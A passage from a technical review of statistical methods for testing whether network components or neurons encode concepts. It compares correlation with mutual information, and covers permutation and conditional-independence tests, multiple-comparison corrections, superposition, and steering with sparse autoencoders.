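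One study compared absolute Pearson correlation with mutual information from a Gaussian copula estimator, using the same shuffled data and the same search for delays between behaviour and brightness. It left out the animal's position. Mutual information found 5,297 dependencies that were significant and exceeded the chance level by more than 0.04 bits. Correlation detected 54% of these, and only 30% of those involving the direction of the head or body. Mutual information detected 82% of the 5,297 pairs with the strongest correlations.

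The gap is smaller if one includes weak dependencies. Without the 0.04-bit requirement, mutual information found 22,402 significant pairs and correlation 19,040.

Much of the difference also came from how Pospelov and colleagues prepared the variables. A Gaussian copula estimator by itself misses a neuron that responds most at medium speeds, so they gave it each continuous variable together with its squared distance from a central value, and replaced each direction with sines and cosines. They computed correlation on the raw variables. When they used the transformed variables for correlation too, most of the asymmetry disappeared. Correlation then detected 75% of the dependencies that mutual information had found, and mutual information detected 80% of the strongest correlation pairs.

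Their simulations show a similar pattern. Each of 500 artificial neurons responded to one of 20 variables, and the researchers varied the strength and reliability of the responses over 54 combinations. For continuous variables, each neuron responded within a window covering 15% of the variable's values. Mutual information had a higher F1 score than any other method in 47 of the 54 combinations. When responses were strong and reliable, it found more than twice as many true neuron-variable pairs as correlation did under the same shuffling procedure. For on/off variables, it only matched a simple ratio of average activity.

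### The test mattered more than the measure

In the same simulations, the choice of significance test affected the results more than the choice of score. Textbook tests assume that every sample is independent, but neighbouring samples are nearly identical because the glow takes about two seconds to fade and behaviour changes slowly. When Pospelov and colleagues used such tests, only 6–13% of the detected pairs were real, averaged over all conditions, compared with 5% for random guessing. Using mutual information did not prevent this.

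They solved the problem by shifting the record of behaviour relative to the record of brightness and recomputing the score at each shift. This breaks the link between the two records but preserves the slow changes within each. When responses were strong and reliable, 99% of the pairs that mutual information then detected for continuous variables were real.

Searching for the best delay caused a smaller error. The researchers picked the most favourable of about 20 delays before testing, so in recordings deliberately mismatched with behaviour, a test meant to pass 1 unrelated pair per 1,000 passed 5 or 6. The 0.04-bit requirement lowered the rate to 0.6 per 1,000 or less.

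A component can show a real dependence on one variable only because that variable covaries with another. Pospelov and colleagues found that about a fifth of the neurons that responded to anything seemed to respond to two or more behaviours, a pattern called mixed selectivity. After they accounted for behaviours that occur together, the number of such neurons fell by 41%, from 1,480 to 868.

That percentage depends heavily on decisions the researchers made beforehand. They settled most cases with fixed rules, such as counting a response to freezing only as freezing and not also as rest, or checking whether a neuron's preferred place lay inside a labelled zone. They tested only 260 pairs of related behaviours using conditional mutual information, and the test kept both behaviours in 93% of them. Some false cases probably remain, since 4.5% of simulated neurons with a single true preference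 still seemed to have several after the same procedure, compared with 11.2% of the real selective neurons.

### Why the results differ

Most of the conflict between the studies disappears when the types of variable are considered separately. With a 0/1 label, correlation detects any component that rises when the concept is present. Nearly all the artificial components in these comparisons were of this kind. In the mouse simulations, mutual information also had no advantage when the behaviour was a binary variable (on or off).

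Correlation can miss single-peaked responses. If a component fires only on the top 15% of an evenly spread variable, its correlation with that variable is 0.62. If it fires only on the middle 15%, the correlation is zero, although the response is just as sharp.

Correlation works worst for direction because the angle's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a neuron fires whenever an animal faces within 45 degrees of a preferred direction, with all directions equally common and measured from 0 to 360 degrees. The neuron's correlation with the angle is 0.50 if the preferred direction is 270 degrees, but zero if it is 180 degrees. In both cases, a linear combination of the angle's sine and cosine has a correlation of 0.74 with the firing.

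The studies also had different aims. Pospelov and colleagues wanted to detect any dependence, and mutual information helps with that because it ignores the direction of a response. They then had to account for direction in part by adding a filter that excluded neurons that were less active during a behaviour or at higher speeds. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to find the right description of a component that fires on its concept, and correlation helps with that because it has a sign.

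### From mice to artificial networks

The figures of 54% and 30% don't apply to artificial networks. They depend on the behaviours that Pospelov and colleagues chose, on ten-minute recordings and on a slow, noisy signal. With an artificial network, a researcher can read the activations exactly and run the network on as many inputs as needed. Pospelov and colleagues write that biological and artificial settings are not directly comparable.

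The arithmetic of single-peaked responses does apply to network components, because it doesn't depend on any property of brains. Suppose a researcher labels texts by the month they describe, from 1 to 12, with all months equally common. A component that fires equally on December and January texts, and on no others, has zero correlation with the month, because 12 and 1 average 6.5, the same as all the months together. Its mutual information with the month is 0.65 bits. A 0/1 label for those two months would give a correlation of 1. For graded or cyclical concepts, choosing a suitable label or transformation can therefore matter more than choosing between correlation and mutual information.

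The warning about significance tests probably applies to text too, because neighbouring words in a document, like neighbouring moments in a recording, are not independent.

It is unclear how many hidden components, like the signed one, respond to a 0/1 concept in both directions. Gurnee and colleagues filtered such neurons out, and most of the units that Oikarinen and colleagues tested could hardly respond that way. A quick way to look for them is to compute the correlation twice, once with the activation and once with its squared distance from its average, and to examine any component for which only the second correlation is large.

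## Telling dependence from chance when many components are searched

A researcher who runs any of these checks over a whole network gets thousands of scores and looks first at the highest. Even if no component is related to the concept, each score will differ a little from zero by chance, and the highest will be the one that chance raised the most.

### The best of many chance correlations

Suppose m components are all independent of the concept, and a researcher computes their correlations with the label over n texts. If the activations are well behaved, each correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Multiplied by √n, it roughly follows a standard bell curve. The size of the largest one follows in three steps:

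1. The probability that a value from a standard bell curve exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2).
2. Among m components, the expected number above t is therefore about m × e^(−t²/2).
3. The highest value lies near the point where this expected number drops to one, which is t = √(2 ln m).

Dividing by √n gives

largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

| Components searched | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
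|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The topic component's correlation of 0.30 is far above chance with 10,000 texts, but it would not stand out from chance correlations in a search of 100,000 components on 100 texts. The number of texts matters much more than the number of components. However, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that for a fixed number of observations, the largest chance correlation approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

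The formula slightly overestimates the maximum. A more exact formula in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives 0.14 instead of 0.15 for 100,000 components and 1,000 texts. It assumes the components are unrelated, but real components often resemble one another. This tends to lower the maximum, because similar components tend to score high by chance together, but the effect was not very strong in the paper's simulations.

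Combining components makes the problem worse. In one of their examples, a regression picked 25 of 47,292 gene measurements from 90 people, and its fitted values correlated at 0.92 with another gene's activity. They argue that this correlation should be compared with the best fit that any 25 of 47,292 unrelated measurements could achieve.

### Rare concepts and extreme activations

If the activations follow a bell curve, the formula holds however rare the concept is. For sparse components, it can fail when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts contain the concept, and a component fires on a single text. If that text happens to contain the concept, the correlation is 0.31, twice what the formula gives for the best of 100,000 components. Among 100,000 such components, about 1,000 would reach 0.31 by chance. If half the texts contained the concept, a component that fired on just one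 of them would have a correlation of only 0.03.

A graded component with one enormous activation behaves the same way, because that one text almost entirely determines the correlation. Ignoring components that fire on fewer than ten texts doesn't solve the problem either. Of 100,000 components that each fire on ten random texts, about eight would fire on at least three of the ten texts that contain the concept, giving a correlation of at least 0.29.

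### The permutation test

A permutation test avoids these formulas by measuring what chance produces on the data at hand. It works for any dependence measure:

1. Compute the score from the activations and the labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts. This breaks any link between label and activation but leaves the prevalence and the activations as they were.
3. Recompute the score in exactly the same way, repeating any choice of bins, kernel or threshold that depended on the labels.
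4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people when its brain scans were analyzed with a standard method. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles B. But the p-value can't go below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles.

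A permutation test accounts for an estimator's bias at independence because the scores from shuffled labels have the same bias. With 1,000 texts, 10 of them containing the concept, and 50 bins, an independent component's estimated mutual information averaged 0.025 bits. Shuffled labels give the same average, so a researcher who runs the test will see that a score of 0.028 bits is not unusual for an independent component.

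Subtracting the shuffled average doesn't correct the bias when the dependence is real. Suppose a component's bins perfectly separate the ten texts with the concept from the rest. Its estimated mutual information is 0.081 bits, which is correct because it equals the label's entropy. Subtracting the shuffled average of about 0.025 bits would make the estimate almost a third too low.

Shuffling all the labels doesn't rule out confounding either. The topic component passes this test easily, because shuffling breaks the label's link with both the subject and the component. Shuffling labels only among texts on the same subject is a better test here. The topic component fires on all of those texts, so every shuffle gives the same score as the real labels and p is 1.

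*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of restricted shuffle. Its probes separate successful from failed hidden states taken from a model's written reasoning, but a state's position in the reasoning also predicts success. Shuffling labels only among states at the same position preserves the link between position and success. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so position alone does not explain their performance.

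### Correcting for the search

The weakened detector, which fired on only 5 of the 100 texts with the concept, had a p-value of about 0.004. In a search of 100,000 components that are all independent of the concept, about 400 would have a p-value at least that low.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100,000 components, 0.05 becomes 0.0000005, and a permutation test would need about two million shuffles to reach it. The max-statistic method needs far less computation, since a thousand shuffles are plenty. After each shuffle, the researcher scores all the components and records only the highest score. A real score counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. The method automatically accounts for similarity between components. However, a few erratic components, such as those that fire on one text, can greatly raise the threshold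 for all the others. The researcher can remove them beforehand, as long as the choice of which to remove doesn't depend on the labels.

Both corrections limit the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who wants a list of candidates may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components on the list. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most k/m times the target rate, then keeps the k components with the smallest p-values.

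In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) controls the same rate with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no extra information about the label. The method fits a regression on all the features and their knockoffs, and keeps a feature only if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small language model against the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. With a target rate of 10%, the method kept 129 features.

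Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious. But the rejected features may still carry information about sentiment, because the regression can leave out a feature when another carries the same information, and any test can miss a weak dependence. The 10% false discovery rate is an average over repeated experiments, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false. That rate also depends on treating the features as jointly Gaussian, which poorly describes activations that are often exactly zero.

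### Confirmation and size

Testing the highest-scoring component on new texts is simpler than correcting for the search. If the best of 100,000 unrelated components has a correlation of 0.15 on 1,000 texts, its correlation on another 1,000 will be around zero, give or take 0.03. The second test involves only one component, so it needs no correction. Components that do depend on the concept usually score lower on the new texts too, because the search tends to select those whose scores were raised by chance. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples of the concept in each half, which matters most when the concept is rare.

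Even a confirmed dependence may be too small to matter. A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value for judging this, because it gives the range of sizes compatible with the data. To compute one by bootstrapping, a researcher draws texts with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping each activation with its label, and recomputes the score. After many repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

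Shuffled scores can't replace this step. For the detector, 95% of shuffled correlations fall within about 0.02 of zero, while its real correlation of 0.59 is uncertain by about 0.06 either way. If the researcher found the component by searching, the interval should come from the held-out texts.

Bootstrapping causes problems when estimating mutual information. It repeats some texts, which creates ties that distort nearest-neighbour estimates, and it adds upward bias to plug-in estimates.

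### Tokens from the same document

Many studies score components on tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads, instead of whole texts. Tokens from one document share a subject, an author and a style, and the network computes each activation partly from the tokens before it. These tokens are therefore related, like neighbouring moments in the mouse recordings, and 10,000 tokens provide much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated texts.

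Suppose the tokens come from 100 documents of 100 tokens each, and the label applies to whole documents. If activations on two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.2, chance correlations with the label have a standard deviation of 0.046, instead of the 0.01 expected for independent tokens. The sample then provides about as much information as 480 independent tokens. An unrelated component would have a correlation beyond ±0.09 about one time in 20, but a correlation of 0.09 is nine standard errors from zero in a textbook test that assumes independence. The largest correlation among 100,000 unrelated components would be about 0.2 instead of 0.05.

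Shuffling labels among individual tokens has the same flaw as the textbook test. When each document has one label, the researcher should shuffle labels among documents. When each token has its own label, the researcher can swap whole label sequences between documents of equal length. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks trained on artificial sequence tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Swapping whole sequences preserves any link between a label and its position, so the fair baseline is the accuracy achievable from position alone. Probes trained on the swapped labels stayed at that baseline, about 50% for the odd-or-even task, while probes trained on the original labels were almost perfectly accurate.

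Likewise, a bootstrap should draw whole documents, and a held-out set should contain no documents from the search. If all 100 tokens with the concept come from three documents, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 100.

### Two tests of the same kind of network

In January 2026, Knauer and Rodner searched the neurons of TabPFN for diagnostic codes, using a formula for chance instead of shuffling. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by mutual information and derived two scores from the rankings. A neuron's salience for a code is minus the natural logarithm of the share of neurons that rank at least as high, so the top neuron gets ln 2,304, or 7.74. Its selectivity for the code is that salience divided by the sum of its saliences for all the codes.

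They then picked the neuron and code with the best combination of the two scores in each of four prediction tasks:

| Task | Salience | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four were significant. The last row shows a weakness of ranking, since some neuron always comes first even if none is connected with the code. Salience can't be significant on its own here because its smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of neurons, and the Bonferroni correction multiplies that by twice the number of neurons times the number of codes, so the result is always above 1. Selectivity therefore effectively decides the outcome, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

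They also doubt the null model behind the selectivity test. It treats a neuron's saliences for different codes as independent draws from one distribution, although the codes form a hierarchy, the neurons belong to layers, and some codes have little data. A neuron that carries little information about anything may rank low for nearly every code, so a single high ranking by chance would give it a high selectivity more often than the formula predicts. Even taking the test at face value, they considered the top selectivity of 0.73 too low to claim that any neuron responds to only one concept.

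ConceptTracer, which Knauer and colleagues presented in April 2026, replaces the formula with a permutation test. Salience is now the normalised mutual information, so it reflects the strength of the dependence and not just a rank. Each shuffle keeps a patient visit's codes together, which preserves the relationships between codes, and a max-statistic correction accounts for the search. The team also dropped codes with fewer than 100 examples. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective.

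The two codes that gave the significant results in January, for congenital malformations and transport accidents, are not among those with the best combinations of scores in April. The version of TabPFN, the scores and the selection of codes had all changed, so the April results don't cleanly refute the January ones. The new test is clearly better, but it still assumes that visits are interchangeable. The original training records contain 353,150 visits by 182,588 patients. If several visits by one patient remained after the researchers reduced the sample, they should have kept each patient's visits together when shuffling.

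### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also succeed by memorising instead of by reading the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) test for this with the control task that Voita and Titov later used, which gives each word one random part-of-speech tag wherever it appears. A probe can predict these tags on new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, which is unrelated to the TabPFN score of the same name.

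On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies) was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way of regularizing probes, did not consistently raise selectivity.

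Shuffling labels one example at a time is a much weaker control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes to sort the evidence given to a language model into three classes, and reports accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and about 0.33 with shuffled ones. The low figure rules out luck and certain errors in the analysis, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because even a probe that memorises its training data can't predict freshly shuffled labels on unseen examples.

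Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity therefore depends on how easy the words are to identify as well as on the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found that selectivity for two measures of sentence structure rose steadily during training but stayed negative, because word identity is easier to identify from the network's activations than structure is.

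High selectivity is also easy to overinterpret. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But a probe on the topic component could also have high selectivity, because a random label for each word is unrelated to the text's subject. Memorisation is less of a concern for a single component anyway, because a probe with one input and one threshold can memorise very little.

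### Networks with random weights

Researchers can also run the whole analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. This tests whether training created the dependence, which shuffling the labels can't test.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models and of copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which marked words activated that feature. In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When they fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each word, scores fell close to chance. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while those in the later layers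 of trained networks responded to a wider range. A random network's activations still carry information about which word it received, which helps explain the similar scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a test by using 100 randomised networks in place of shuffled labels. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is in the input and survives random processing. The test measures how much training added.

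Searching a large set of features can also produce high scores by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. They selected the best single feature for each concept, such as sentiment, profession or programming language. Probes on these features averaged 0.69 accuracy, compared with 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders and 0.50 for guessing. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance.

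"Chance" means something different there than in the formula for the largest correlation. The activations came from a trained language model, so even a random direction through them can depend on sentiment, and that dependence would also appear in new texts. A permutation test would correctly show it to be significant. The comparison undermines the claim that the autoencoder discovered the concept, but someone who only needs to detect the concept could still use the feature.

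## When real dependence does not show encoding

A component can pass every test for chance without encoding the concept. The topic component's correlation of 0.30 would recur on new texts because that component does depend on the concept, but it depends in much the same way on anything else that appears only in texts on its subject. A different dependence measure wouldn't help, because every measure so far compares one component's activations with one list of labels. Neither contains information about related concepts, other components or what the network does with the activation.

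### Holding the subject fixed

To test whether the topic component responds only to the subject, a researcher needs a third list, giving the subject of each text. The component and the concept are conditionally independent given the subject if, among texts on the same subject, knowing the activation doesn't change the probability of the concept. Correlation, mutual information and kernel measures each have a version that tests this.

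Partial correlation fits one straight line to predict the activation A from the third variable Z, and another to predict the label Y from Z. It then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. The same number follows from three ordinary correlations:

partial correlation = (r(A,Y) − r(A,Z) × r(Y,Z)) / √((1 − r(A,Z)²)(1 − r(Y,Z)²))

Suppose a slightly unreliable topic component fires on nine tenths of the texts on its subject, whether or not they contain the concept. Its correlation is 0.28 with the concept and 0.94 with the subject, and the subject's correlation with the concept is 0.30. The component's partial correlation with the concept, controlling for subject, is zero because 0.94 × 0.30 = 0.28. For the original topic component, the partial correlation is undefined (0/0) because its activation never varies within a subject. If the detector's false alarms are equally common on all subjects,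 its partial correlation is 0.57, close to its ordinary correlation of 0.59.

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, explain that zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables are jointly normal. When they are not, partial correlation misses the signed component for the same reason ordinary correlation does, and it can be large even when there is no conditional dependence. For example, if Z is graded and both the component and the concept are most common at its two extremes, a straight-line fit on Z removes none of that shared pattern.

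Conditional mutual information avoids both problems:

I(A; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | A, Z)

Conditional mutual information is zero only when the two variables are conditionally independent. In the running example, the label has 0.081 bits of entropy, and 0.047 bits remain once the subject is known. Also knowing the topic component's value removes none of those 0.047 bits, while knowing the detector's value removes 0.029.

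The kernel version works on pairs of texts. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, describe it in a form that has three steps:

1. Predict the kernel features of the activation from Z and keep the errors. Do the same for the label.
2. For each pair of texts, compute how similar their activation errors are, how similar their label errors are and how similar their values of Z are.
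3. Multiply the three similarities and average the products over all pairs.

With suitable kernels, the true value is zero only under conditional independence. The similarity of Z matters because a component might rise with the concept on one subject and fall with it on another, and these effects could cancel in a plain average.

This test has a reputation for reporting dependence that isn't there. He et al. trace the problem to the first step. If both predictions miss the same effect of Z, the errors still share that effect, and the test reports it as a link between component and concept. No test can fully avoid this problem when Z is continuous. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that a test which limits false positives for every continuous distribution detects real dependence no more often than it raises false alarms. He et al. give the example of two variables that both depend on the thirtieth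 decimal place of Z. The variables seem strongly dependent even with Z held fixed, unless the researcher knows to look at that digit.

The problem is much easier when Z takes only a few values, as a subject label does. The researcher can then test for dependence within each subject, for instance with the restricted shuffle described earlier. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of properties held fixed. Ten yes-or-no properties divide the texts into up to 1,024 groups, and only 100 texts in the running example have the concept.

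### Concepts that nobody labelled

A researcher can control only for measured variables. If nobody had recorded the subject of each text, the topic component would pass every conditional test. Averin and colleagues show more generally that an unmeasured common cause makes two variables dependent and that a causal search then wrongly infers a direct link between them. Behaviours that varied together caused the same problem in the mouse recordings.

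The choice of comparison texts can hide a rival concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the data contain only people's names, a neuron for anything political will do as well as one for politicians. If the data contain politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general will look just as good, because few random words refer to people. A useful comparison set needs both names of people who aren't politicians and political words that don't refer to people.

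Holding more things fixed is not always safer. Suppose a researcher studies only texts that a filter has flagged for containing either dangerous chemistry or computer code. A flagged text without code must be about dangerous chemistry. Within this set, a component that responds to code will depend strongly on the chemistry label, even if code and chemistry are unrelated in ordinary text.

### Matching many components to many concepts

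Related concepts also distort scores for whole sets of components. The mean correlation coefficient matches each concept, or "factor", to the component that correlates with it most, using no component twice, and averages the correlations. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on recovering known factors and found that 25 relied on this metric. They then tested it and other metrics on synthetic encoders. They drew values for the factors and computed the components from them by formula instead of training networks, so any wrong score had to come from the metric.

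In one test, every component mixed all the factors, so the mean correlation coefficient should have stayed well below 1. Instead, it rose as high as 0.97 as the factors became more correlated with one another. A two-factor example shows why. A component that adds two uncorrelated factors of equal variance has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If the factors correlate at 0.8, their sum has a correlation of 0.95 with each, although it tracks neither one in particular.

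Joshi and colleagues set four requirements for a metric. Its score should be unaffected by correlations between factors, fall when an independent factor is missing, stay the same when there are surplus components, and be about zero for random components. The mean correlation coefficient failed all four, and gave a perfect score to encoders that had kept only one factor out of ten. A metric based on how far each component matters for a single factor erred in the opposite direction when factors were correlated, and scored mixtures near zero even when they preserved all the information. The variance that a linear probe explains was unaffected by correlation between factors, but it doesn't show whether the factors are in separate components or mixed together. Every metric failed in at least one common setting.

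One of their practical rules seems too strict. They call the mean correlation coefficient unreliable whenever the number of components is more than a tenth of the number of samples. But their formula for random components, the same one given earlier for the largest chance correlation, gives only 0.04 for 4,096 components and 10,000 texts. The failures caused by correlated factors are more serious, because extra data doesn't remove them. All the encoders were artificial, so it is unclear how often these failures occur in trained networks.

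### Concepts spread over several components

Conditioning on another variable can also reveal dependence. Each unit of the hidden pair scores zero on every pairwise measure, but given the other unit's value, it carries all 0.081 bits of the pair's information about the concept.

Ohm's law is a milder example. Current and resistance together determine voltage, but neither does alone. In tests with a redundant factor of this kind, Joshi and colleagues found that no metric distinguished leaving it out from losing information. Some metrics counted the omission as a loss, and others did not account for missing factors at all.

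Gurnee and colleagues found a real case of a concept shared among neurons in the Pythia language models. For each of 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", they looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons separated their target almost perfectly on the test phrases, but on a much wider range of text the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", and each also responded to many other things, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

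The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a combination of neurons. Short phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any word. Apart from the phrase they share, the three neurons respond to mostly different inputs, so only that phrase strongly activates all three.

A simplified version shows how much a pairwise score can miss. Suppose each of three units fires on all 100 texts with the concept and, independently of the others, on 5% of the 9,900 texts without it. Each unit has a correlation of only 0.40 with the concept, and five out of six of its firings are false alarms. But all three fire together on only one or two texts without the concept, so a rule that requires all three has a correlation of about 0.99. A linear probe can learn this rule, unlike the hidden pair.

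A probe that succeeds with several neurons and fails with one isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, which together would identify athletes. They also found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, which could combine with a football neuron to identify living female footballers. Checking which neurons are active together distinguishes the athlete case from superposition, because usually only one sport neuron responds to each athlete. The check doesn't work for living female footballers, because the neurons that identify them should all be active at once, as in superposition.

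### What joint measures cost

Joint measures can recover all of this information, but they need more data and a much larger search. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion groups of three. Besides the optimal sparse probe, Gurnee and colleagues use a method that starts with a large linear probe and repeatedly discards the neurons with the smallest weights. Both methods begin with the filter by mean difference, which would remove both units of a hidden pair.

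A probe that multiplies pairs of activations could find the hidden pair, but it would have to learn a weight for each of the layer's eight million pairs from 100 examples of the concept. Even without the products, a linear probe on 4,096 neurons can usually fit any set of labels on 4,000 texts.

Recent work tries to narrow the search by grouping related features before using any labels. Sparse autoencoders often divide a concept among several features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, from absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. Absorption could explain some of a detector's misses. The 20 texts it missed might all be about one kind of reaction that has its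 own feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts with a continuous range of values, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. In language models, the activations for such a concept often lie along a curve or surface, and sparse autoencoders tend to cover it with many features that each respond to one stretch. Any one feature can therefore correlate only weakly with the concept as a whole. To find which features belong together, the researchers record which are active on each input and fit a coupling to every pair, positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. On synthetic data, the groups they found matched the true ones. They warn that the method is unreliable when features respond to parts of several concepts.

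Feature directions alone are not enough to find such groups. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that two features with overlapping directions affect each other only if they are active on the same inputs. They measure the interaction as the overlap multiplied by the average product of the two activations, which is zero for features that are never active together.

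Another approach trains groups of directions from the start, but one concept can still end up in several groups. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) tries to prevent this by using labelled objects in images to guide the training. This requires labels again, so a group may track something that merely accompanies the labelled object.

### Representing a concept without controlling it

A network might not use a component that tracks the concept, even if no related concept explains the score and no other components are needed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how well good dependence scores predict what happens when a researcher changes a feature. They generated sentences from a grammar so that each had a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They ran two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on the sentences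 and examined several types of sparse autoencoder features.

The features did well overall on the usual correlational metrics. Most were informative about only one of the four concepts, which counts as high disentanglement, and simple probes could recover every concept almost perfectly. They did less well on completeness, which measures how far each concept depends on a single feature. A probe generally needed about ten features before its performance stopped improving.

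Next, the researchers took the feature that correlated most with each value of each concept, set it to five times its highest natural activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how all the concepts changed. They computed two scores:

- Independence is the change in a concept when its own feature is steered, divided by the total change in that concept when the features for other concepts are steered.
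- Selectivity is the change that a feature causes in its own concept, divided by the total change it causes in the others.

Neither score has an upper limit of 1. The table gives averages, with the best single result in brackets, for autoencoders trained on data in which the concepts were nearly uncorrelated:

| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity |
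|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K (keeps only the largest activations) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Trained on differences between paired sentences | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unrelated concepts together moved more than three times as much as the target. Each comparison had seven to nine unrelated values, so on average each one moved about two fifths as much as the target. Training on strongly correlated concepts did not consistently raise or lower the scores.

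When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. Each feature moved several concepts by itself. The experiment covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, and the features were steered at five times their highest natural activation, which is extreme. Still, it shows that a feature can be informative about one concept and influence many.

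Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer a partial explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*: the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control the output. For each feature in two Gemma-2 models, they listed the 20 tokens that its output direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score is the rise in a listed token's probability, adjusted for its rank, when the researchers turn the feature up on a neutral prompt.

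Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. One early feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect until the model began repeating "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Amplifying a later feature, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write fluently about hair.

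The definition of the input score probably exaggerates the separation. A feature that fires just before the word "hair" and helps predict it would score zero, because the words that activate it are not the word it promotes. The feature's activation could still depend strongly on whether a text is about hair.

The practical result is better supported. Steering improved when Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold gain over earlier published results on a steering benchmark, but their unfiltered features already did better than those results. Compared with the unfiltered features, the best filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the features with the highest statistical scores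 are not the best set to steer.

### When tracking is enough

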